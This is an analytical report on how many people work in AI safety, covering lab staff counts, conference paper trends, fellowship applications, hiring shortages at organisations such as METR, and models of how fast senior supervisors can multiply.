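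Glass.ai used a broad definition of AI safety work. It looked for people who keep models aligned with human values, keep them secure, or try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also considered staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people work on harms to individual users, so they fall outside AI safety if the term covers only large-scale harm.

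Even so, three of the labs said the result was too low, again without giving their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the count of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

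The comparison with McAleese is striking, considering that only six months separate the two counts.

| Lab | McAleese, technical | McAleese, non-technical | Glass.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | none listed | 119 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | 45 | 20 | 254 |
| All four | 85 | 20 | 373 |

McAleese does not list xAI, but that can explain little of the difference unless xAI has a very large safety staff. Glass.ai found three times as many people at Anthropic as he did, and almost four times as many at the other labs. Hiring between September and March could hardly explain so large a gap. The broader definition probably explains much of it. Some of the rest is probably because McAleese inferred staff from publications, and security engineers and people who build safeguards into products may publish nothing.

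Anthropic's objection also has some merit. If 1,000 engineers outside the safety teams each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 FTEs that a search of job titles would miss. But the labs look better if outsiders believe the number is high, and only they can show that it is. A low count helps Olson's argument that the labs neglect safety, but the wide definition works against that bias by raising the count. For the four labs together, 373 is more believable than 105, though it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

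### Papers and their authors

Many people who publish safety research work at universities that aren't on any list of safety organisations, so they have to be found through their papers. In 2026 a team with a small grant from BlueDot used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety.

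Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar count using 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics. Her aim was to see whether safety research addresses racial harm, and she found that it almost never does, but her count is also a useful check on the other one. She defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classed ordinary reliability work separately.

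| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Silva's safety papers at ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two series agree closely, but they are less independent than they look. The conferences overlap, and both teams used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those models may apply similar criteria for what counts as safety. Silva therefore repeated part of her classification with a model from another family. The two models gave the same answer for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics candidates, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or a side remark. Most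 papers passed the second test, so the models would often have agreed on it by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A person reviewed 131 labels on which the models differed and chose the original model's label 96 times.

Most of the authors seem to work outside the organisations that McAleese counted. The BlueDot-funded team also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a model check whether each one was an author's employer, a supporter or only mentioned in passing. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a name on the list. In 2026, about 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. The number of papers without a tie rose from four to about 800, much faster than the thirtyfold rise in papers with one.

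This search gives a minimum count of papers with ties to safety organisations. It covers only a fixed list of names, the affiliations on the front page and the beginning of the acknowledgements, so it misses a mentor thanked in an appendix. Safety organisations also publish much of their work in blog posts and reports rather than at conferences. The search does show that several hundred papers a year come from people whom a list of organisations would probably miss, but the 84% of papers without a tie do not show that safety organisations do only 16% of safety research.

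One of McAleese's readers estimated that the workforce making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year, faster than the 21% McAleese gives for technical safety staff, which would mean that safety is falling behind. But at the conferences, safety papers nearly doubled every year between 2020 and 2025, while all accepted papers grew by less than 30% a year. These trends could both be real if dedicated safety organisations grew no faster than the AI industry while thousands of other machine-learning researchers began to write about safety.

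Counting people is harder than counting papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted authors directly. They searched 102,329 items from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 had written only about safety, 7,264 only about ethics, and 3,792 about both.

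Of the nearly 10,000 authors who wrote solely about safety, only 1,233 had two or more papers in the collection. The other 87% had one. Many of these were presumably students just starting out, or specialists whom a colleague brought in for a single project. But someone with several papers has more chances to use an ethics term and end up in the mixed group, which contains another 2,328 repeat authors. By this method, the number of people who return to safety research is therefore between about 1,200 and 3,600.

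Even that range is uncertain. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition that includes general work on robustness and explanation, and they counted authors over six years, some of whom have since left the field. They also had no data from NeurIPS or ICML for 2025, a year in which safety papers increased sharply. Someone who wrote two papers in six years may have spent only a few months on safety. A count of authors shows how many people know enough to contribute, not how much work they do.

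For the labs, the share of research that concerns safety might substitute for missing staff numbers. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated this share from 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each lab. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

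Readers showed that the method could not support a ranking of the labs. Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program had not searched, and he agreed that he needed to redo the analysis. DeepMind publishes a lot of work in biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share without taking anyone away from safety. The labs also keep secret most research that improves their best models but are freer to publish safety findings, so the safety share of a lab's published work could rise simply because the lab has become more secretive about everything else. Finke himself says the connection between his measure and what he wanted to know is dubious. His measure gives no reason to revise the staff figures from Glass.ai.

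### The choice of comparison group

Whether AI safety is a small field, as people usually say, depends on what it is compared with. The largest relevant group is everyone who builds AI. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States had AI development jobs as of March 2026. It defined these as jobs that need specialised skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, which includes designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying them.

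CSET trained a program to recognise such jobs in American job advertisements published since 2010, then estimated the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. Its estimate, less than 1% of American employment, is much lower than earlier counts because it leaves out people who merely use AI tools in other jobs.

AI safety looks much less small when compared with other scientific projects. When a reader brought up the 690,900 "green jobs" in Britain, McAleese listed efforts that he considered closer to AI safety, because each was technical, recent and aimed at a specific problem. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, had about 3,000 researchers. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 took about 2,000 researchers and another 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. The ITER fusion reactor has about 2,000 engineers and scientists. CERN, the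 particle-physics laboratory, has about 3,000 researchers on site and some 15,000 collaborators elsewhere. He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. He added the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, as an extreme case.

| Comparison group | Size | Safety count | Members of the group for each one in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project researchers | 3,000 | 600 technical FTEs | 5 |
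| Other papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 | 10,980 | 999 papers | 11 |
| Other staff at the four labs | 10,600 | 373 people | 28 |
| Apollo programme | 400,000 | 1,100 FTEs | 364 |
| US AI development workers | 519,000 | 600 technical FTEs | 865 |

The last ratio, 865 to 1, is more than 170 times the first, 5 to 1, although both use the same count of 600 people. People can therefore truthfully cite a ratio to argue either that the field is tiny or that it is nearly large enough.

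Several rows also compare unlike things. CSET counted Americans, while McAleese counted people worldwide, so a global figure for AI developers would make the ratio larger still. The lab staff include salespeople, lawyers and office managers, so a lab that doubled its sales force would have a worse ratio even if its safety research stayed the same. The row for papers is a proxy for the number of authors, and would overstate the number of safety researchers if many authors write about safety only occasionally.

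If 1% of the American workers whom CSET counted moved to AI safety, the field would gain about 5,200 people, almost nine times McAleese's technical workforce. The world clearly has enough people with technical AI skills to enlarge the field, but there is competition for them. According to the same source, employers in the United States posted 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025. That is about 550 for each FTE in technical safety.

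It is unclear how many of those AI developers would be suited to safety research or would want to do it. Thousands of people apply to fellowships each year, so clearly more people are interested in the field than work in it. But we can't tell from the number of applicants or AI developers how many of them could choose good research questions.

A ratio also can't show that more people would help. If new recruits would have nobody to supervise them, as in the earlier example, it makes no difference whether the AI industry employs 5,000 people or 500,000. Small groups also sometimes achieve a great deal. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize, at a company that employs about 4,000. She uses the example to make a different point, that a lab may spend little on work that earns it praise.

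McAleese cautiously concluded from his list of projects that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The reader who had raised green jobs thought a few thousand might be enough, but that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Comparisons with other projects cannot settle that judgement about risk. McAleese's examples had goals that everyone could recognise, such as a complete genome or a vaccine that worked in trials. AI safety researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like, so nobody can work out from the goal how many people it requires.

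### An estimated range

No one seems to have published a full worldwide head count since McAleese's, so a current estimate has to combine the three methods. The table below gives such an estimate, in FTEs, for around the start of 2026. "Labs" means OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of organisations other than the labs | 520 | 520 | 780 |
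| Non-technical staff of organisations other than the labs | 350 | 470 | 700 |
| Labs | 105 | 373 | 750 |
| Authors with no tie to a safety organisation | 0 | 700 | 1,750 |
| Total, rounded | 1,000 | 2,100 | 4,000 |

The first two rows use McAleese's lists, excluding the labs. The low estimate cuts the non-technical figure by a quarter, on the assumption that some institutes on the list mostly study other things. The high estimate raises both figures by half, the smaller of the two undercounts his reader suggested.

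For the labs, the low estimate uses McAleese's figures and the middle one uses Glass.ai's. The high estimate doubles Glass.ai's figure to allow for the labs' claim that much of their safety work happens outside the safety teams.

Estimating the number of authors in the last row requires the most guesswork. Silva found 1,282 safety papers in 2025. If 84% of them had no tie to a safety organisation, the same share as at ICLR and ICML in 2026, that leaves about 1,080 papers. Roytburg and Miller found 3.2 different authors for every paper in their collection, which gives roughly 3,500 people. The middle estimate is based on the assumption that they spend a fifth of their working time on safety, and the high estimate on the assumption that they spend half. The low estimate excludes them, because many may study a topic such as interpretability for reasons unrelated to large-scale harm.

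Some people appear twice in the middle and high columns, because McAleese's list already includes about a dozen university groups whose papers may show no tie to a tracked organisation. The totals also omit some people, such as engineers who work on safety at companies that don't publish and aren't on any of the lists. The totals are somewhat out of date, and each would be about a fifth higher by late 2026 if the field has kept growing at McAleese's rate of 21% a year.

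In a forum discussion, a member of MATS's staff estimated the field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, which matches the upper half of this range. The assumption that most affects the total is the share of working time the authors spend on AI safety. Raising it from a fifth to half adds about 1,050 FTEs, nearly as many as McAleese found in the whole field.

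## What applications, fellowships and unfilled jobs show

Thousands of people apply to AI safety fellowships every year, yet some of the field's best-funded employers can't fill their posts. People cite the applications as proof that the field has plenty of recruits, and the vacancies as proof that it has too few. Many applications and unfilled jobs can coexist if the applicants can't do the vacant jobs, if employers fail to recognise good applicants, or if suitable people have better offers from AI companies.

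### The queue for fellowships

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to graduate in 2026. The acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research. She also counted 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, and guesses that they produce several hundred fellows a year. It is unclear whether the 2026 estimate includes them.

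The number of applications overstates the number of applicants when people apply to several programmes. Programmes that together fill 1,000 places and accept 3% of applications receive about 33,000 applications. If each person applies to five programmes, those applications come from about 6,700 people, and roughly one in seven gets a place.

Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite the queue, so a lack of places is not what keeps people out of them. The author suggests that the governance programmes with empty places may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. Alternatively, mentors may turn away anyone they have doubts about, because a weak fellow takes up months of their attention. The programmes could help settle this by publishing, for each cohort, how many applicants met the basic requirements and how many of those got an offer.

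### How selective programmes lose good applicants

Staff who receive thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each. Even the best hiring assessments predict job performance only moderately well, so some rejections are close to random.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme with 30 places. Each has a true quality (how good their research would turn out to be) that nobody can observe. The programme scores everyone and admits the 30 highest scorers. How many of the 30 best applicants get in depends on the correlation between score and true quality, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

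| Correlation between score and true quality | How many of the best 30 get in |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the programme rejects 24 of the 30 best applicants. It still chooses much better than a lottery would, since the average fellow is better than about 87% of the pool. But it also rejects about 113 people who are better than the average fellow. The organisers would see a strong cohort and have no way of knowing how many good applicants they had rejected.

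The calculation assumes that scores and true quality together follow a bell curve and that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. The correlation of 0.5 is also assumed, since no fellowship seems to have published a measured one. It would be higher in a pool with many hopeless applicants, because reviewers can easily tell those from serious ones. The table counts people without accounting for the value of their work, so if the best few applicants are many times as productive as the rest, as some people in the field believe, the same 24 rejections would mean a far greater loss of valuable work.

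Having several programmes helps a little. If a second programme with 30 places scored the same 1,000 people and made independent mistakes, about 11 of the best 30 would get into at least one. Real programmes see the same CVs and references, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

Noisy selection can explain why good applicants go unhired, but it can't by itself explain why jobs stay unfilled, because an employer could still hire the applicant with the highest score. Jobs stay unfilled when employers would rather hire nobody than that applicant.

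### METR's vacancies

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what frontier AI models can do without human help. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, although it had raised substantial funding. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 gives a fuller account of the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). In it, Barnes says that METR would ideally be many times larger, and the researcher Neev Parikh says that the shortage already limits which questions it can study, especially about how models reason internally.

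The head of a nonprofit normally gains by telling donors that money is short, so Barnes's statement that it isn't deserves some weight. METR's later fundraising supports her, with commitments of about $71 million secured over six months, as Business Standard also reports. At $600,000 each, including benefits and overheads, 35 employees would cost $21 million a year.

The job advertisements are weaker evidence. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offered $285,548 to $503,116 for a research post in Berkeley. The advertisement went up on March 10 and was still on a job board on June 12. But an employer that is always recruiting may hire several people through one advertisement, so the dates don't prove that the post stayed empty.

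Pay may also matter more than Barnes's account suggests. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, but it offers no shares, as 金融界 points out. At a fast-growing AI company, an employee's shares may be worth more than their salary, so some of the people METR wants may exist but be unwilling to take a large cut in total pay. METR's president, Chris Painter, thought more company employees might join if the government set up a clear system of regulation.

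METR can fill a post without enlarging the field. Rai (2026) reported in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to do independent evaluations at METR. He may well do more good there, since he wants to inform the public from outside the companies, but Anthropic has lost a safety researcher. It is unclear how often METR hires from within the field. In one online exchange, someone involved in its hiring said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant replied that about half the people on the staff list had been working or looking for projects in the field for four to eight years.

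Demand for METR's kind of work could soon rise sharply. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), supporters of outside audits warn that too few people have the skills to carry them out. A proposal in Massachusetts would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question AI companies. Irwin writes that training the staff may take longer than many people realise. Painter is more optimistic and thinks the field could grow very quickly once the industry agrees on norms or a government sets clear rules. Both may be right if regulation draws experienced engineers out of AI companies faster than anyone could train new ones.

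### Generalist posts and the people who apply for them

METR's difficulty in hiring researchers seems to conflict with the claim that researchers are easy to find. In the spring of 2026 two field-building organisations argued that the field's largest shortage was of generalists. They said that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the basic requirements of strong commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

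Seniority probably explains much of the conflict. An applicant can be qualified for a junior research post and still be unable to lead an investigation at METR. Hiring managers told MATS that the lack of senior researchers also makes them very selective about juniors.

The two organisations based their claim on their own hiring, anecdotes from their networks and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They did not say how many vacancies there were or how many qualified applicants each had. They were also recruiting for a new three-month programme to train 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a clear interest in the shortage being real.

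They also compared some 20 research fellowships, which produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year, with seven non-research programmes, which produce about 300. That is about the same as the ratio in the field's workforce, which they estimate at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred non-researchers. The imbalance in training would therefore show a shortage only if the field now needs a larger share of generalists than it has. The organisations believe it does, because they think the field has more good ideas than it can carry out and that AI may automate research sooner than other work. Their estimate that existing programmes lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year is stronger evidence of a shortage.

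Other people think employers create much of this shortage themselves. A small team of aspiring generalists interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. One had gone through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Five said employers had combined unrelated tasks in one job, and four said job titles did not match those used elsewhere, so a specialist might never find the advertisement.

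The employers' accounts lend some support to this. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that each round usually produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready for the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of five. In earlier interviews by the same team, one organisation said it had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made a large difference.

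But candidates who look ready can't always do the job. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A person who has hired for technical teams argued in an online discussion that a researcher can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical training can't easily learn to judge which research matters. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that newcomers could learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring.

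The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a problem. Most of their sample had responded to their first article, and people who had found jobs easily had less reason to respond.

Context may be necessary for some generalist jobs and only helpful for others. Deciding which research teams to expand requires understanding the research, but running hiring or organising a conference may not. Field-building falls somewhere in between. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside the community. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people have no shared professional community and that their job titles rarely identify them. Another reader disagreed, pointing to the environmental, labour and social-justice movements, which have tens of thousands of organisers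 and their own networks. The author's reply shows at most that experienced field-builders are hard to find, which doesn't mean they are scarce.

Employers might also be too afraid of hiring the wrong person. Some interviewees described an explicit preference for leaving a post empty. Suppose an employer could fill a post six months sooner by accepting a 20% chance of a bad hire instead of 10%. The extra risk would outweigh the six months gained only if a bad hire did more damage than five years of a good employee's work is worth. A disastrous head of operations could perhaps do that much damage at a tiny organisation, but most bad hires surely do less.

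### Security specialists, policy staff and founders

There is at least some data on demand for security skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis which found that almost half of the AI lab posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills, and very few programmes train people in them. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, so the share may reflect its editors' priorities as well as the labs' needs. The share also doesn't measure how long the jobs stayed open. New AI models can do more and more security work, so the labs' needs in two years are hard to predict.

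Policy employers have published almost nothing recent about their needs. The most detailed public account dates from 2023, when think tanks, nonprofits and labs wanted researchers who could develop their own research agenda. Unpublished data described in the review suggests that these employers now want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The review's findings are less certain for this part of the field than for any other.

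Evidence of a shortage of founders is even weaker. The author knows of no incubator (a programme that helps founders start organisations) that has reported a lack of promising applicants. She guesses that new AI safety organisations number in the low tens each year and that perhaps only a few have much effect. McAleese's growth rate for technical organisations implies about 14 new ones in the latest year, which fits her guess but doesn't show whether 14 is too few.

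There are reasons to expect a shortage of founders. They take a large personal risk, and in AI safety they gain little extra pay or status over researchers. Incubators and funders also want evidence of credibility, which people usually earn through research fellowships, so someone who is good at building organisations may never earn it. But the same facts would fit a field with plenty of willing founders and too little support for them. An incubator could distinguish between these explanations by reporting how many rejected applicants were good enough to fund.

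A shortage of leaders is even harder to detect. When an organisation can't find a director, a researcher may reluctantly take the job out of a sense of duty. The job is then no longer vacant, but the organisation has one fewer researcher.

### Where the fellows go

If fellowships turn out more than 2,000 people a year and 80% of them stay in AI safety, they would add more than 1,600 people to McAleese's count of 1,100, and the field would more than double in a year. His data show growth of only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a figure from MATS that 80% of MATS alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. A separate compilation across several programmes also found about 80%, though its author listed reasons to doubt the number.

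At least one of the numbers must therefore be misleading. One likely reason is that several fellowships count the same person, since researchers usually attend two or three. Retention may also be lower elsewhere than at MATS, which is unusually prestigious, and McAleese probably undercounted the field. The table adds these corrections one at a time.

| Assumption added | People who join | Size of field before | Growth in a year |
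|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fellows, of whom 80% stay | 1,600 | 1,100 | 145% |
| Each person attends two programmes | 800 | 1,100 | 73% |
| Only half of them stay | 500 | 1,100 | 45% |
| The field is nearly twice as large | 500 | 2,100 | 24% |

With all three corrections, the result is close to the growth McAleese measured. None of them needs to be extreme, but other combinations would also produce a similar result. Some fellows already had jobs in the field when they started, and some experienced people leave every year. McAleese's rates cover the years up to 2025, when programmes were probably smaller, so the field may be growing much faster in 2026. A head count in 2027 would show whether growth did speed up. Until then, there is no good basis for adding the number of fellows to the number of workers.

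The alumni figures rely largely on what former fellows tell the programmes, and those who left the field have less reason to answer a survey or keep in touch. If a programme with 1,000 alumni heard from 600 and 480 of those worked on AI safety, it could report 80%. If the other 400 had all left the field, the true figure would be 48%. The figures also depend on what counts as working on AI safety, which might include a further fellowship, a part-time project or a doctorate on a related topic.

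Even an accurate figure of 80% wouldn't show that a fellowship caused anyone to stay. If a programme admits the most committed 3% of applicants, most of its alumni will stay in the field, but many of them would have found another way in. A programme that admits less committed people may retain fewer but change more careers. MATS also reports that 10% of its alumni founded AI safety organisations. There may be fewer new organisations than founders, because one organisation can have several.

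Some fellows may go on to make AI systems more capable, since AI companies want researchers who can train and test large models. A former fellow might join a lab's safety team and later move to the team that trains its next model, and an alumni survey that records only the employer would not show the move. No programme seems to have published the share of its alumni who work on capabilities. If it were 5%, 2,000 fellows a year would supply 100 capabilities researchers a year, and the harm would depend on how easily the labs could have hired others. Programmes could ask alumni every year which team they work on.

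### When a career change is worth attempting

A person deciding whether to join the queue needs to know if the attempt is worth its cost. A model published in 2025 treats the decision as a gamble. A software engineer leaves her job and applies for AI safety posts until she gets one or her savings run out. While searching, she loses an amount *c* each year in income, donations and other benefits of her old job. She makes *r* applications a year, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth a total of *V* to her, counting the change in salary and the value she places on the work over all future years, with later years discounted. The gamble is worth taking if her expected gain per year of searching exceeds the cost:

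r × p × V > c

The lowest acceptable chance of success per application is therefore c / (r × V). Suppose she loses $50,000 a year (c), makes 24 applications a year (r) and values success at $150,000 (V). Her threshold is 50,000 / (24 × 150,000), or about 1.4%. If she has savings for six months, she can make 12 applications, which at that threshold give her about a 15% chance of a job. She would still break even on average, because each application costs her only about $2,100 and success is worth $150,000 to her. A careers adviser could therefore encourage people in her position in good faith, even if most of them failed to find a job.

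That calculation counts everything she would achieve in the job as her contribution. But if she hadn't applied, the employer would have hired someone else, so her real contribution is the difference between what she and that person would achieve. The size of that difference depends on how ability varies among applicants.

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 30 jobs, employers can rank them perfectly, and ability follows an exponential distribution, in which exceptional people exist but are not vastly better than the rest. The average hire then achieves about 4.5 times as much as the average applicant would. But a newcomer who knows nothing about her own rank and gets hired adds, on average, only as much as one average applicant would achieve, because the person she displaces is nearly as good. Having more applicants doesn't change this, because the people hired and the people they displace both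 get better.

The conclusion changes if a few people are enormously better than everyone else. Being hired from a larger pool of applicants is then stronger evidence of being one of them, so a successful newcomer's expected contribution grows with the size of the pool. A very large pool can then be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because the extra applicants occasionally include someone extraordinary.

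Failed applications also harm the field, because the engineer does no useful work while she searches and may stop donating. In one version of the model with extreme differences in ability, the field did best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals had reason to keep joining until there were about 178,000. Both numbers depend on an invented link between the length of the queue and the chance of success, and nobody has measured how ability varies among applicants. It is more certain that the organisations that encourage people to apply don't bear the losses when those people fail.

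Several simplifications make the gamble look better than it is. In the model, each application has an independent chance of success, but someone who lacks the skills for one post probably lacks them for similar ones. The model also leaves out founding an organisation. Recent graduates give up less by trying, so the warning applies mainly to people in the middle of a well-paid career. The model's author advises them to apply for a few posts before leaving their jobs, and to lower their expectations if they are refused a career-transition grant.

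How far to lower them depends on how well selectors can tell good candidates from bad ones. In the screening example, a random applicant has a 3% chance of being among the best 30. A rejection lowers that only to 2.5%, because the programme rejects most of the best 30 too. After five rejections from selectors who make independent mistakes, the chance falls to about 1%. An offer raises it from 3% to 20%.

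## Supervision and support for researchers in the field

If junior researchers need senior ones to train them, the number of seniors limits how many juniors the field can train, and so how many seniors it will have a few years later. A shortage of supervisors could therefore slow the field's growth for years, even with plenty of money and applicants. The most detailed evidence of such a shortage comes from two sets of interviews by the fellowship programme MATS.

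### The two MATS interview studies

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They wanted to test the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. The claim fitted medium-sized organisations best, but even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas.

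The interviewers described three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an agenda someone else has set. Connectors link theory with experiment and open new lines of work. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute most by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced researchers often combine these strengths. MATS used the same types in a second study, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025.

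| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Strong at frontier labs, small organisations and universities | Still strongest in technical research, though employers expect AI agents to take over much of the work |
| Connectors | Low, since most small organisations already had a founder with an agenda | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
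| Amplifiers | Strong at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Rising, especially in governance |

In 2024 many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. These numbers don't show which type's shortage was holding their organisations back. A member of the study team estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so an organisation that wants only a few managers may be unable to hire anyone else until it finds them. Someone who worked on interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) at Anthropic said that manager was their team's most important open role and had been hard to fill.

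The low demand for Connectors partly reflects whom MATS interviewed. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built around its founder's agenda has little need for another founder, even if the field needs more organisations.

By late 2025, interviewees were describing a lack of supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. An organisation whose seniors are fully occupied has no time to train anyone, so it hires only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers. It also can't risk a bad hire, so it chooses people it has worked with before or whom a trusted colleague recommends. Juniors without such connections miss the jobs in which they would have learned to work independently, so few of them become seniors and the shortage continues.

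This account is plausible, but MATS itself calls it a synthesis of interview impressions. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which doesn't give the number of interviewees who described each step. Only a few interviews were about governance. MATS also stands to benefit from the account, because it runs a fellowship that lets employers observe candidates at length before hiring them, and it ends the report by inviting donations.

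Some interviews also point to other causes. A few large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people but could not get internal approval for the posts. The forecast about Connectors is especially uncertain because interviewees in 2024 disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the later report's author replied that MATS had not specifically checked.

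In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a researcher who ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, gives another reason for selective hiring. So many good people apply that employers can choose those who will be useful almost immediately, whereas employers in other industries expect to train newcomers for months. If that is the reason, AI safety employers could train juniors but don't need to.

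Vacancies could help distinguish the two explanations. Employers fill their posts if they have many trained researchers to choose from, but leave posts empty or never create them if they lack supervisors. METR has had difficulty hiring researchers, which suggests that experienced people, at least, are scarce.

### How fast supervisors can multiply

A simple model shows how much a lack of supervisors could slow the field. Suppose each senior takes on 0.75 juniors a year and training lasts four years, so that a senior whose places are full has three juniors at once, as in the earlier supervisor example. Suppose also that 40% of juniors become seniors and that 10% of seniors leave each year. These numbers are illustrative guesses. If the number of seniors grows at a steady rate g, then:

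g + 0.10 = 0.75 × 0.40 × e^(−4g)

The left side is the number of new seniors per existing senior that the field needs each year to replace those who leave and grow at rate g. The right side is the number it gets. The last factor adjusts for this year's new seniors having begun training four years ago, when there were fewer seniors to take them on.

The equation gives a growth rate of about 10% a year. At that rate, the field had two-thirds as many seniors four years ago, so for every 100 seniors today, 20 new ones arrive and 10 leave each year. Someone who ignored the training delay would expect 30 to arrive and predict 20% growth, twice the correct rate.

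The next table doubles or halves one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly growth in seniors |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half as many seniors leave | 13% |
| Training takes two years, but seniors take on no more juniors | 13% |
| Each senior takes on twice as many juniors | 19% |
| Twice the share of juniors become seniors | 19% |
| Training takes two years, and seniors fill the places this frees | 26% |

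If only one of the four numbers changes, the intake of juniors and the share who become seniors matter most, and they matter equally because the equation multiplies them. But halving the training time has the largest effect because it also doubles intake. A senior with three places can take on 1.5 juniors a year if training takes two years, compared with 0.75 if it takes four.

Growth could also be much slower than 10%. If cautious employers cut intake from 0.75 juniors a year to 0.5, growth falls to 6%. If fewer than 13% of juniors become seniors, the number of seniors shrinks.

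In the long run, the numbers of juniors and seniors in the model grow at the same rate. McAleese measured growth of 21% a year for all technical staff, about twice what the model predicts. The model's guesses may be too pessimistic, each senior may be supervising more juniors than before, or many seniors may come from outside the field. For outsiders alone to explain the 21%, 18 experienced people would have to join from other fields each year for every 100 seniors already there. A yearly count of senior researchers that recorded where each had trained would show which explanation is right.

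### What support researchers get

People who receive supervision can report on it more directly than employers can. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed a cohort of 63 fellows and their mentors for *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Fellows reported a median of two hours a week of contact with a mentor and an average of three. They rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, though one fellow met a mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and did most of the project alone.

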